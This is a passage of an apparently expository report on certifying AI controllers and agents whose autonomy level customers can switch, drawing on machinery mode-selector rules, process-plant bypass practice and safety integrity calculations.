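# Certifying AI systems whose level of autonomy is a customer setting

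## What does it mean for autonomy to be a customer setting?

An autonomy setting determines which actions an AI system may take without a person's approval. Refineries, IT departments and security teams can now buy software with such a setting. At the lowest level, the system only gives advice. At a middle level, it prepares an action and waits for someone to accept it. At the highest level, it acts immediately and people learn of the action afterwards. The supplier ships one product, and the customer chooses the level, usually after the sale and sometimes more than once.

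In safety engineering, the established way to show that a dangerous system is fit for use is to write a safety case, a structured argument about a stated use in a stated place. A product whose use the customer can change from a menu fits that practice badly. How badly depends on what the setting changes, which varies a good deal between products.

### Products that already have the setting

Imubit sells a learned controller for process plants, a traditional field for safety engineering. It sits above the ordinary control system and sends it new setpoints (target values for temperatures, flows and the like) every minute. Customers begin in open loop, where people make the moves themselves, guided by the model's predictions. In closed loop, the controller writes the setpoints directly. The plant's engineers set limits on its moves and can confine it to a single unit, and operators can take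 it out of service. Imubit advertises that the step from open to closed loop "needs no new tools and no new architecture". That is convenient for the plant's engineers, but it means that anyone who has to argue that the plant is safe must account for a large change in use that leaves almost no physical sign.

A gradual start of this kind seems to be common. The refining magazine PTQ, in its *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), describes AI controllers that begin in advisory mode so that operators can compare the recommendations with their own intuition. Closed-loop control is also already in industrial use. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, reported that several of its reinforcement-learning agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases, and connected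 them to the existing control system to keep the plant's own safety functions. Early results include 10% to 15% less amine and steam use and far fewer manual interventions by operators. Yokogawa lists the drop in interventions as a benefit, and it may well be one, but it also means that people at the plant now correct the process by hand much less often.

Microsoft's *Run modes* describes this setting for its Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud systems. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action, such as restarting an application, and an administrator approves or denies it. In Autonomous mode, the agent takes the action and reports what it did. The customer sets the mode separately for each response plan and each scheduled task. Approval applies only to operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent sends emails and chat messages without approval in either mode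 unless the customer adds other controls. The agent as a whole defaults to Review, but new response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and advises customers to watch the proposals for two to four weeks, then switch a trigger to Autonomous if they consistently approve its proposals.

Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* describes an agent that handles employees' support requests, such as requests for access to an application. An administrator on the customer's side chooses supervised or autonomous mode for each type of request and can change it at any time. In supervised mode, a team member starts a whole plan and the agent then works through the steps, so one click accepts several actions. In both modes, the agent pauses at steps where it has low confidence, which Atlassian says include irreversible steps. Atlassian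 does not let any customer select autonomous mode for requests about onboarding new staff. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* describes two similar modes. In the supervised one, a named "support user" authorises the agent's actions.

In cyber defence, requiring human approval can make a system less safe. Darktrace sells a tool that blocks suspicious connections or quarantines devices, either after a person approves the action (Human Confirmation mode) or on its own. The customer's security team can limit it to certain hours, devices or events. According to the company, many organisations start with human confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks. Darktrace's *Stop the clock* describes an attack in which the tool recommended blocking a malicious download, then waited for a person while the attacker moved on to the next stage. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but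 it is easy to see how some dangers can grow while a system waits for approval.

With one medical product, by contrast, an outside organisation assessed the riskier mode before any customer could select it. mylife Diabetes Care's *CamAPS Liberty* describes a switch in a phone app that controls an insulin pump. Users normally count carbohydrates and give a dose before meals, but with the switch on, the system manages without either step. The patient turns it on in the settings menu and gets a training video the first time. The maker excludes pregnant users and children under 13. CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) records that the developer first obtained approval from its notified body, an independent organisation that checks medical devices against European law. The switch also changes the algorithm, which Close Concerns'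 *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* (2026), a trade memo, describes as a "more proactive" version.

### The vocabulary of a safety argument

The usual definition of a safety case comes from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. As quoted in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, meant to show that a system is safe enough "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The regulator sets a goal, and the company that builds or runs the system argues that it has met that goal. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that it can become a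 paperwork exercise and that there is little robust evidence of its effectiveness.

The argument rests on an analysis of what could go wrong. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines the standard terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the heat from a chemical reaction. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as a vessel bursting. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

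A safety function is one that reduces a risk and whose failure can increase that risk. An example is shutting a feed valve when a vessel gets too hot. Engineers use safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4 to grade how reliably a safety function must work, with 4 the most demanding.

An operating mode is a defined state of a machine or plant with its own permitted functions and protective measures. An autonomy setting resembles an operating mode, and suppliers often call it a mode, but it may lack protective measures of its own. Switching a support agent from supervised to autonomous changes what it may do, but whether any protective measure also changes depends on the product.

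The last term is the learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, point out that developers do not define such a component's objectives directly. They train it on examples of the task, which it must then perform on new data. An assessor can read the rule that determines how a conventional controller responds to a blocked coolant line. A learned controller has no such rule, so the assessor has to rely on tests, analysis of the trained model and the surrounding system.

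### Three things that "autonomy level" can mean

"Autonomy level" can mean what a system is able to do, what its owner permits it to do, or what the people around it actually leave it to do. These can easily differ.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil rates an AI agent's capability, from C1 to C5, separately from its allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5. Capability determines the highest autonomy level allowed, and the organisation chooses a level within that limit by asking how much damage an error could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would answer for it. One of the company's systems helps engineers work through roughly 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It can carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but the company allows it only to advise (A2), because nobody can check its findings against an independent ground truth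 or reverse a wrong sizing decision once the equipment is down the well.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, draw a similar distinction from the developer's side. They treat the user's role as a deliberate design decision. With the model, its tools and its surroundings all fixed, a developer can still choose whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In products with an autonomy setting, the developer has handed part of that decision to the customer.

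*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes whether a person must approve an action as a matter of design. Whether anyone can undo the action depends on the action itself, so permission should not be treated as a measure of reversibility either. Turning approval off removes the chance to check an action beforehand, but it doesn't make any individual action harder to undo.

How much people actually let a system do is harder to establish, because no configuration file records it. It can be less than the setting permits. In *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, Buenemann, writing for Imubit, says that operators who distrust a controller's moves can switch it off. A refinery may therefore have authorised closed-loop control and still run by hand for long stretches.

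Oversight can also loosen as users gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that in Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Some of that rise may reflect who keeps using the tool. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, so checking fewer individual steps isn't necessarily neglect. Whether this kind of oversight works as well in a chemical plant depends on how fast things go wrong there and whether an operator would notice in time.

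### An example: the reactor controller

In a hypothetical case, a chemical plant buys a learned controller for one reactor, a stirred vessel into which the plant feeds a reagent. The reaction gives off heat, which water in a jacket around the vessel carries away. If the reagent goes in too fast for the water to remove the heat, the temperature rises, which speeds up the reaction and releases still more heat. Engineers call this thermal runaway, and it can burst the vessel.

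Every ten minutes, the controller reads the plant's temperatures, pressures and flows and calculates two new setpoints, one for the feed rate and one for the jacket temperature, which makes 144 pairs a day. The basic process control system (BPCS), the ordinary control system that runs the plant, applies them. A safety instrumented function (SIF), separate from both, uses a sensor, some logic and a valve to shut off the feed if the vessel gets too hot. A relief valve is the last resort. The plant's engineers have fixed an upper and a lower bound for each setpoint.

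The controller has three settings. The supplier ships it set to "advise", and a site engineer with a password can change the setting in a menu. The approver is the operator on shift.

| Setting | What the controller does with new setpoints | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Displays them | Enters them by hand, alters them or ignores them | The old setpoints stay |
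| Act after approval | Displays them and holds them ready | Accepts or rejects them | The proposal lapses and the old setpoints stay |
| Act alone | Sends them to the BPCS at once | Watches, and can switch the controller off | The new setpoints take effect |

The software is identical in all three settings, with the same trained network, inputs and bounds. Only the need for approval differs. In some real products, the software changes too. The insulin app changes its algorithm along with the mode. At Imubit, the customer first works with a predictive model, and a controller trained against that model later closes the loop.

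As the last column of the table shows, if the operator is inattentive, no move takes effect under the first two settings, while every move, good or bad, takes effect under "act alone". Making no move can also be unsafe. If the vessel is already warming and the controller has proposed a colder jacket, the delay causes harm, much as in Darktrace's account of the waiting security tool.

On the ExxonMobil scale, "advise" corresponds to A2 and "act after approval" to A3. "Act alone" could be A3 or A4. Zheng and colleagues accept unapproved actions at A3 if someone can reverse them or if other measures limit the damage, and their example of an irreversible action is a control command to an industrial chemical process. Restoring the old feed rate, for instance, doesn't remove the reagent already in the vessel. The setting therefore fits A3 only if the protection around the reactor limits the damage.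 Otherwise it belongs at A4, where they ask for significantly stronger justification. Their capability scale is less helpful because they devised it for agents that plan and use software tools. It would probably rank a narrow controller like this one near the bottom, although the controller can run the reactor unaided.

### The claim comes before the choice

Zheng and colleagues count it as an advantage that an organisation can switch a system between advice and supervised action without reassessing its capability. They are right about capability, because the network that runs the reactor on Friday is the same one that gave advice on Thursday. But a safety case makes a claim about a particular use of the system, and switching from advice to supervised action changes that use.

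McDermid and colleagues give a parallel from robotics. A humanoid robot in a retirement home may be physically the same as one in a factory, yet the hazards and the measures against them differ. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering explain the underlying logic in an article for KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. A step in the safety argument often holds only under assumptions, such as that the user is experienced, and the developers have to write these down. For partly automated systems, the most important assumption is often that a person oversees the system. Habli and colleagues observe that designers of such systems have so far relied on human oversight as a central way to reduce risk, and have often designed the systems around it.

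Suppose the reactor's supplier writes its safety case for "act after approval". One premise is that a trained operator looks at each proposal and rejects the dangerous ones. The supplier completes the safety case and sells the controller. Six months later the site engineer, pleased with the results, selects "act alone". The test reports are still accurate and the code hasn't changed, but the premise about the operator is now false, so the conclusion that depended on it no longer follows. The supplier may not know that the setting was changed, and the site engineer may not know that the safety case relied on an operator checking each proposal.

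If the supplier limited its claim to "advise", its document would stay correct, but the plant would have no argument for the setting it actually uses. To claim all three settings in advance, the supplier would have to argue for "act alone" at plants it has never seen, whose cooling, staffing and protection vary.

The premise can also fail without any change to the setting. If the night operator accepts all 72 proposals in a twelve-hour shift without reading them, the menu still shows "act after approval" and the safety case still formally applies.

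## How do machinery and process safety control a mode that a user can select?

Engineers have long built machines that are safe in one mode and dangerous in another. A milling machine cuts metal behind a closed door, but the person setting it up often works with the door open and a hand near the tool. The machine therefore has a separate setup mode with its own limits on speed and movement. Process plants make similar arrangements for start-up, maintenance and manual control. Much of this practice could apply to the reactor controller and its menu, but only where the reasons for the rules also apply.

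### The selector in European machinery law

The EU Machinery Regulation is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive in January 2027. Section 1.2.5 of its Annex III sets out the essential safety requirements for selecting operating modes. If a machine has several modes that require different protective measures or work procedures, the manufacturer must fit a mode selector that locks in each position. Each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode. The selected mode must override all others, but the emergency stop must work in every mode. Another selection method, such as a password, can replace the physical switch if it restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator.

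Some jobs require an open guard or a disabled protective device. The selector must then do four things at the same time:

- disable all other modes;
- let hazardous functions run only while someone keeps a control pressed;
- allow them only in reduced-risk conditions, and prevent hazards from linked sequences, in which one movement triggers the next;
- prevent anyone from setting off a hazardous function by acting on the machine's sensors, deliberately or not.

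If a machine can't meet all four, the selector has to activate other protective measures that make the area safe to work in. Either way, selecting the mode replaces the protection it removes with others. By contrast, when the site engineer selects "act alone" on the reactor controller's menu, the operator's check disappears and nothing replaces it.

The duty to fit a mode selector depends on whether the modes need different protective measures, so it can apply even if the supplier's software is identical in all three settings. If the safety case relies on the operator to reject dangerous proposals, "act alone" needs another protective measure to replace the operator. The Regulation may or may not legally cover control software for a chemical reactor, but the same reasoning applies.

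Section 1.2.1 comes closer to AI products, with special rules for control systems that have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour or logic and work with "varying levels of autonomy". Such a system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times so that it stays safe. Where software performs a safety function, the system must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year so that a national authority can check compliance. These rules suit a robot arm better than a chemical controller. For the reactor, the closest equivalent of a movement space would be the bounds on feed rate and jacket temperature. A network that stops learning before delivery may not count as self-evolving.

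A stricter rule in the same section covers all machinery, with or without learned components. The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and the control system must prevent the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. Machinery law counts people who adjust and maintain a machine as operators, so a site engineer with a password would be one. Read literally, the rule requires the supplier of a machine with an autonomy setting to show that each setting is safe where the customer will use it. The supplier must make any other setting impossible to select, and a warning in the manual would not be enough.

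Annex III also requires a machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or illegitimate, and of any change to the software or its configuration. A log of interventions and safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. An investigator could use these records to establish when the reactor controller changed to "act alone". The supplier still might not know about the change, because these sections do not require the machine to report it to anyone.

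Designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", an ergonomics requirement that is awkward for every product of this type. Under "act alone", the operator's remaining job is mostly to watch, for up to twelve hours at a time.

### A mode for working beside a running machine

Machine tools have a risky mode that customers wanted and regulators disliked, and its eventual acceptance into a standard is unusually well documented. The standard, ISO 16090-1, covers milling machines and similar equipment. India adopted the second edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Machine Tools Safety* (2024). For numerically controlled milling machines, the standard provides the following modes.

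| Mode | Guards | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic (MO 1) | Closed | Full performance |
| Setting (MO 2) | May be open | Feed of 2 m/min at most, or steps of up to 10 mm; the spindle must stop within two revolutions |
| Manual intervention (MO 3), optional | May be open | Feed of 5 m/min at most, or steps of up to 10 mm; the spindle must stop within five revolutions; a program runs only while the worker holds an enabling device |
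| Service, optional | May be open | Only for service staff whom the manufacturer or supplier has trained; the spindle must stop within five revolutions |

An enabling device is a switch that stops the movement when the worker lets go. It works well for short jobs but badly for long ones. In KAN's *"Process observation" operating mode*, Christoph Meyer and Helmut Bach describe difficult, protracted work on expensive workpieces, during which nobody can reasonably hold a switch the whole time. DGUV's *Prozessbeobachtung in der Fertigung* (2018), a guidance paper from the German statutory accident insurers, gives the example of robots that rebuild valuable parts by welding on new material. Someone occasionally has to watch the weld from close by to adjust it. On some machines, letting go of the switch mid-job can considerably damage the material or the machine.

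Workers who can't do a job in any of the official modes tend to bypass the safeguards. According to KAN, companies often defeated the guards, sometimes permanently, without trying to find a safe solution. *VDW Looks to Strengthen and Clarify Standards for Occupational Safety*, a 2017 article about the German machine tool builders' association, describes a popular tool for this, the "Golden Tongue", a key that makes the control system register an open door as closed and locked. The association cites surveys by the accident insurers in which the accident risk was about 10 to 20 times higher in troubleshooting and maintenance, where guards are routinely defeated, than in undisturbed production.

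The insurers' answer, first issued in 2009, was an additional mode called "process observation". It lets people watch an automatic process with the guards open for a limited time, under substitute protection. The argument for it is that workers will go near the running machine anyway, and a mode designed for this is safer than a guard they have disabled. Much the same argument applies to AI products. If the reactor controller offered only "act after approval", a tired operator might accept every proposal without reading it or tape down the accept key. An openly selected "act alone" mode with proper protection could be better.

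The insurers did not, however, leave the choice to the customer. DGUV sets out nine criteria that a manufacturer should work through before supplying the mode. The procedure begins when the customer asks to get closer to the process. The manufacturer checks whether the standard modes would do, perhaps with the help of a video camera or a sensor that picks up sound through the machine's structure. The customer then has to give convincing reasons why the mode is unavoidable for its production, such as cuts of a hundredth of a millimetre or castings that vary widely in size. The two sides must discuss this in person, because a ticked-box form is not sufficient evidence.

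Next, the manufacturer defines the intended use of the mode precisely, assesses the added hazards and reduces them by technical means. It can limit speeds and travel, switch off every axis that the job doesn't need, block automatic tool changes and fit a separate key switch. If the remaining risk is too high, the manufacturer may provide the mode only if the customer can reduce that risk enough with specially qualified staff, regular documented instruction and protective equipment. The manufacturer then includes those measures in the operating instructions as requirements, together with the customer's reasons for needing the mode.

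For the reactor controller, this would mean that "act alone" does not appear on the menu until the supplier and the plant have agreed why the plant needs it and what will protect the reactor. The German criteria also differ from Microsoft's test for its repair agent, which is a few weeks of consistently approved proposals. Those approvals show how well the agent has done so far, but not whether the work can be done in a safer mode, which is what the German criteria concern.

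### Objections to the mode

Meyer and Bach support process observation but call it a last resort, and they report that customers often demanded it too hastily, when technical alternatives turned out to exist. They also note that part of the protection consists of selecting and training workers and controlling the key, so it works only if managers enforce the rules. If a company discovers only after buying the machine that it needs process observation, the manufacturer has had no chance to design a suitable mode, and the company has to find organisational measures on its own. In their experience, solutions that satisfy the law are then hard to find. A customer who activates an autonomy setting six months after the sale is in a similar position, except that the mode already exists.

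Britain's Health and Safety Executive objected to all of operating mode 3, including its extension, process observation, saying that the mode did not satisfy the Machinery Directive. It argued, among other things, that the mode did not make full use of the available technology. Meyer and Bach replied that nobody had reported an accident during its use on machine tools. That is some evidence of safety, but they don't say how many machines used the mode or for how many hours, and Meyer chaired the ISO working group on the safety of machining centres.

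The first edition of ISO 16090-1, in 2017, included the mode although the UK committee had voted against it. The national foreword to BSI's *Machine tools safety* (2018) gives the committee's reasons. The committee found no clear list of circumstances that would justify the mode and feared that builders would supply it where nobody needed it. It criticised the protective measures as a common minimum that took no account of the particular job. It also objected to letting builders omit the enabling device for ergonomic reasons if they substituted other engineering measures.

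The critics largely got their way on the last point. The foreword to the second edition of ISO's *Machine tools safety* (2022) states that the third mode now requires an enabling device in every case. The edition also shortened the name "mode of safe operation" to "mode of operation". But the jobs that had led to the exemption remain, and a note in the text reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards says that holding the device for a long time may be impracticable. In that case, the builder can provide an additional mode with further protective measures, which the standard does not specify because the possible processes vary too much. The hardest cases are therefore left to the individual builder and its risk assessment. DGUV's *Prozessbeobachtung in der Fertigung* (2023) still offers the nine criteria for them, and still warns against bypassing guards without substitute protection, including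 with "hidden" key switches.

In the article *VDW Looks to Strengthen and Clarify Standards for Occupational Safety*, Peter Steger, a design engineer at the German machine builder Grob, describes a "Grob operating mode" that the company uses for test runs. The mode goes beyond the speed and other limits of the standard modes, and only Grob's highly qualified staff use it. Customers have asked Grob to enable it for their maintenance workers, but Steger says this is not permissible unless the customer puts appropriate measures and processes in place. The mode would be technically the same in either factory, but Grob can vouch for the training and supervision only in its own. Similarly, a supplier that has run its learned controller autonomously on a test reactor for a year can't vouch for the training and supervision at the plant of a customer who asks for the same setting.

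Machine tools are easier to control in one respect, because their risky mode is slow and production pressure pushes people out of it. ISO 16090-1 notes that the limited functions of the third mode motivate workers to switch back to the faster automatic mode, in which the guards are closed. DGUV likewise recommends restricting speeds and movements so that nobody runs the machine continuously with open doors. By contrast, the reactor controller's "Act alone" setting saves the operator 72 decisions a shift and probably improves the yield, so people who have selected it have little reason to leave it.

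### How reliable the selector has to be

A worn contact or a software fault in a mode selector could leave the machine in one mode while the display shows another. Machinery engineers therefore treat mode selection as a safety function and give it a required performance level under ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related machine controls. The levels run from a to e, with e the strictest, and each corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. Level a allows a PFH of up to 1 in 10,000, or about one dangerous failure in 14 months of continuous operation. Level c requires a PFH below 3 in a million, or about one failure in 38 years.

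The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces requires level a for mode selection on a milling machine with only the automatic and setting modes, and level c on one with more than two modes. A level as low as a is enough for the two-mode machine because opening the guard and holding the enabling device activate the necessary safety functions themselves. Selecting the wrong mode therefore does not by itself create a hazard, even though the switch decides whether someone can put a hand near a cutter.

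The reactor's menu would need the same justification for that low requirement. If a fault made the controller treat "act after approval" as "act alone", proposals would take effect before the operator had accepted them, and no open door or released switch would reveal the fault. The fault is tolerable, and a modest requirement is enough, if the high-temperature SIF and the relief valve can deal with anything the controller might do within its bounds. But if the safety case relies on the operator to reject bad proposals, the software that enforces approval is part of a protective measure and must meet a correspondingly strict requirement. There will be little evidence of how often an ordinary web menu fails.

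*Sicherheitsbezogene Betriebsarten an spanenden Werkzeugmaschinen der Metallbearbeitung* (DGUV, 2021), from the German insurers, divides the selection system into three parts. An access system, such as a key or password, determines who may choose a mode. A selection device registers the choice, and an activation system passes it to the safety controls. DGUV would treat all three as safety-related, but accepts an ordinary access system if selection and activation are safety-rated. ISO 16090-1 instead classes access as security, outside the safety-related controls. Under either approach, a strong password does not protect against a selector that fails after an authorized person has used it.

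Access to a mode should also depend on its risk. Under DGUV's scheme, riskier modes require higher qualifications to select, and a person allowed to select one mode may also select those that require lower qualifications. Only one safety-related mode may be active at a time. If a condition is missing, the display should show the operator which condition it is.

General standards are now starting to cover this practice. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 has new clauses on operating mode selection, remote access and minimising people's motivation to defeat safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' comparison with the 2015 edition. All three are relevant to a product whose supplier or customer can change its level of autonomy over a network.

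### Setting and locking the limits

A mode protects workers only if its safety parameters are correct. Setting mode, for example, keeps the feed below 2 m/min, but whoever enters that limit could type 20 by mistake. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, a parallel standard for machinery, therefore treat entering safety parameters as a safety-related task in its own right. DIN's contents list for ISO 13849-1 has separate clauses on what can influence the parameters, entering them by software, verifying the software tool and documenting the result.

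The usual procedure for configuring a safety device guards against a different error at each step. The engineer uses a dedicated, password-protected tool from the device's supplier, in a known version. The tool rejects values outside the permitted range and sends the rest to the device. The device sends back the values it has stored, and the engineer compares them with the intended ones to catch transmission errors that checking the screen would miss. The engineer then tests the function on the machine, because the intended values may themselves be wrong, and records the values and the tool's version. Afterwards, the settings are protected by the password and usually by a checksum, a short code that changes if any value changes.

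The four bounds on the reactor controller's setpoints are such numbers. Under "advise" they are a convenience, because the operator would probably notice an absurd recommendation, but under "act alone" they may be the only limits on what the controller can send to the BPCS. If the safety case relies on them, the plant has to treat them as safety parameters, with readback, a test and a lock. A process engineer could then no longer widen the feed bound just to see whether the yield improves. For machinery, Annex III similarly requires manufacturers to identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption.

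### Plant modes and bypasses

Chemical plants start up, run, hold, shut down and stop for maintenance, usually without a single switch that selects among these modes. Protection that suits one mode can obstruct another. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, therefore requires a safety requirements specification that describes the plant's operating modes and what each safety instrumented function (SIF) must do in each one. The specification must also consider abnormal modes and work such as sensor calibration, which may call for additional SIFs.

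Suppose the reactor plant has a SIF that stops the reagent pump if its outlet pressure falls too low, since that could mean a burst pipe. The pressure is also low whenever the pump is off, so the SIF would prevent the pump from ever starting. Engineers therefore add a start-up bypass that suspends the SIF for perhaps 30 seconds while the pump builds up pressure. The bypass ends automatically once the pressure has built up or the timer runs out, so nobody has to remember to end it. If the pressure is still too low when the timer runs out, the SIF stops the pump.

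Maintenance is harder, because a technician may need to disable a temperature sensor for an hour while the reactor is running. The specification must cover such bypasses, including written procedures for controlling and clearing them. IEC 61511 permits continued operation with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has determined that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. For example, an operator might watch a second thermometer, with a manual shut-off for the feed within reach. The plant must also limit how long the bypass can last. Keys or passwords protect the bypass switches, and the control room display shows when a bypass is active. After the work, someone restores the sensor, checks that the safety instrumented function (SIF) works again and closes the log entry.

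Switching the reactor controller to "act alone" resembles bypassing the operator's check. The comparison isn't exact, because the operator's approval is not a safety instrumented function (SIF), and how much risk reduction to credit it with has to be calculated. But the autonomy setting lacks the owner, reason, substitute measure and end that a properly managed bypass has, and it stays in place until someone changes it.

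A time limit would be easy to add. The controller could revert from "act alone" to "act after approval" at the end of each shift unless the incoming operator renews the setting. This change would need its own alarm, because an operator who believed the controller was still acting alone would let its proposals lapse, and the reactor would stay on old setpoints while conditions changed.

### Changing mode without a jolt

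Changing between modes has its own hazards, and the order of the steps matters. Most mode changes on a machine tool happen while the machine is stopped. To enter setting mode, a worker must first interrupt the working cycle, and the machine unlocks the door only after that. Selecting a mode must never by itself start a movement.

ISO 16090-1 allows one exception, a change between the automatic mode and manual intervention while the machine is running. To change to manual intervention, the control system reduces speeds to the lower limits and monitors them before it allows the guards to open. To change back, it requires the guards to close before the higher speeds resume. This sequence keeps the protection sufficient for what the machine is doing throughout the change.

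A reactor can't simply stop mid-batch for a mode change, so it needs the rule for running machines. Whatever replacement protection the safety case specifies, such as tighter bounds, a tested safety instrumented function or an alarm, has to be working before "act alone" takes effect and the controller gains access to the basic process control system. When the mode is switched back, the controller should keep that access until an operator has confirmed taking over, or the plant will have neither an acting controller nor an attentive person.

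Process control adds a technique for avoiding a sudden jump. Ordinary control loops switch between manual, where the operator positions a valve, and automatic, where the BPCS calculates the position. In a common design, the calculated output is

*u = K·e + I*

where *e* is the gap between setpoint and measured value, *K* is a fixed gain and *I* is a term that accumulates past errors. If *I* keeps growing while the operator has the valve in manual, the calculated output drifts far from the valve's real position, and the valve lurches when someone switches to automatic. To prevent this, the BPCS continually resets *I* to the actual output minus *K·e* for as long as the loop is in manual. If the valve stands at 40% and *K·e* comes to 5%, then *I* is 35%, the calculated output is also 40%, and switching moves nothing. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

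Plants usually also attach conditions to the switch. The BPCS may block a change to automatic if a sensor reading is invalid, and may return the loop to manual if the reading fails later. When a separate computer supplies the setpoints, as the reactor controller does, the BPCS typically monitors a regular signal from that computer. If the signal stops, the BPCS stops using the computer's setpoints and continues with its own.

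The reactor controller needs an equivalent of bumpless transfer, which the usual formula will not provide. Suppose the operator has held the feed at 80 kg an hour all morning and rejected every proposal to raise it to 100. When the site engineer selects "act alone", the controller's next calculation raises the feed by a quarter. A limit on the rate of change would slow the increase, but the feed would still reach 100. The operator may have had a good reason for refusing, such as a cooling pump that sounded wrong. A sensible condition would block the switch to "act alone" while the controller's proposals and the current setpoints differ by more than a set amount, until someone has explained the difference.

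### A key in the wrong position

None of these arrangements works unless someone checks the selector's position. In 2017, attackers who had broken into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia installed malicious code, later named Triton, on its safety controllers. The controllers had a physical key switch that was supposed to block such changes during normal operation, but someone had left it in the programming position. The attackers made a mistake, the controllers detected a fault and shut down the plant, and the investigation uncovered the code.

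DGUV reports a similar lapse in some machine shops, where the key for selecting modes rarely or never leaves the switch, and suggests personal electronic keys as a remedy. A plant can also have the control system raise an alarm whenever a switch leaves its normal position and repeat it until someone puts the switch back. An autonomy setting in a menu is even easier to overlook than a key, because people see it only when they open the menu. At a minimum, the reactor's main screen should always show the current setting, and a change should alert the shift operator as well as the engineer who made it.

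### What the practice takes for granted

Machinery and process engineers can control modes in this way because they assume that the modes are few and known, that each has a specified behaviour, and that a mode is inactive unless someone selects it. These assumptions are safe for a milling machine, but all of them are less reliable for AI products, to different degrees.

The reactor controller has only three settings, so a safety case could cover each in turn. For Microsoft's repair agent, ten response plans with two modes each give 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. These combinations matter if the plans can affect one another, and two plans may well act on the same application. Nobody will write safety requirements for every combination, so the supplier would have to show that most of them are equivalent or prevent customers from selecting them.

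Specifying the controller's behaviour is a bigger difficulty. In setting mode, an assessor knows that the feed will not exceed 2 m/min for long, because a monitoring function stops the machine if it does. "Act alone" specifies whose consent the controller needs, but almost nothing about what it will do. The bounds help, but they limit each setpoint separately. A high feed rate with a cold jacket could lie within both bounds and still be dangerous, since reagent can accumulate in a cold vessel without reacting and then react all at once when it warms up. An operator might recognise that combination, but if the safety case for "act alone" does not rely on an operator, the plant has to find such combinations beforehand and block them with separate, conventional logic.

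Whether an unselected mode is really inactive depends partly on engineering. When a milling machine is in setting mode, its controls cannot run the full automatic cycle with the door open. The reactor's network, by contrast, calculates the same setpoints under every setting, and under "advise" only a few lines of software keep them from the BPCS. The plant could put that barrier outside the controller, with a key switch that physically interrupts the connection for writing setpoints. The network's direct control would then be as inactive under "advise" as an unselected mode is on a machine tool. An operator could still copy every recommendation into the BPCS by hand.

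## How much protection is needed once human approval is switched off?

When a plant switches the reactor controller to "act alone", dangerous proposals that the operator would have rejected take effect. The high-temperature SIF is then the main safeguard left to stop them. Process engineers have a standard calculation for how reliable a SIF must be. One input is how often the SIF has to act, which changes when the operator no longer approves proposals.

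### Demands and safety integrity levels

A demand is an event that requires a safety function to act. For the reactor, it is any rise in temperature that would end in runaway unless the SIF closed the feed valve. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), from the Norwegian university NTNU and the research institute SINTEF, compares the three modes of operation that IEC 61511 distinguishes. In low-demand and high-demand modes, the SIF acts only on demand. Demands come no more than once a year in low-demand mode and more often than that in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the SIF keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, so its failure alone can lead to an accident.

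Engineers measure a low-demand function by its PFD, the average probability that it fails when it is needed, and a continuous function by its PFH, the number of dangerous failures per hour. For high-demand functions, IEC 61511 allows either measure and, as Lundteigen and colleagues point out, gives no guidance on which to choose. Each SIL covers a range of PFD values and a range of PFH values.

| SIL | PFD | PFH (per hour) |
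|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

To find the PFD that a SIF needs, the plant first decides how often it could tolerate the hazardous event. If the SIF is the only protection, the event happens whenever a demand comes and the SIF fails, so its frequency is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. Rearranging gives

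*required PFD = tolerable frequency / demand rate*

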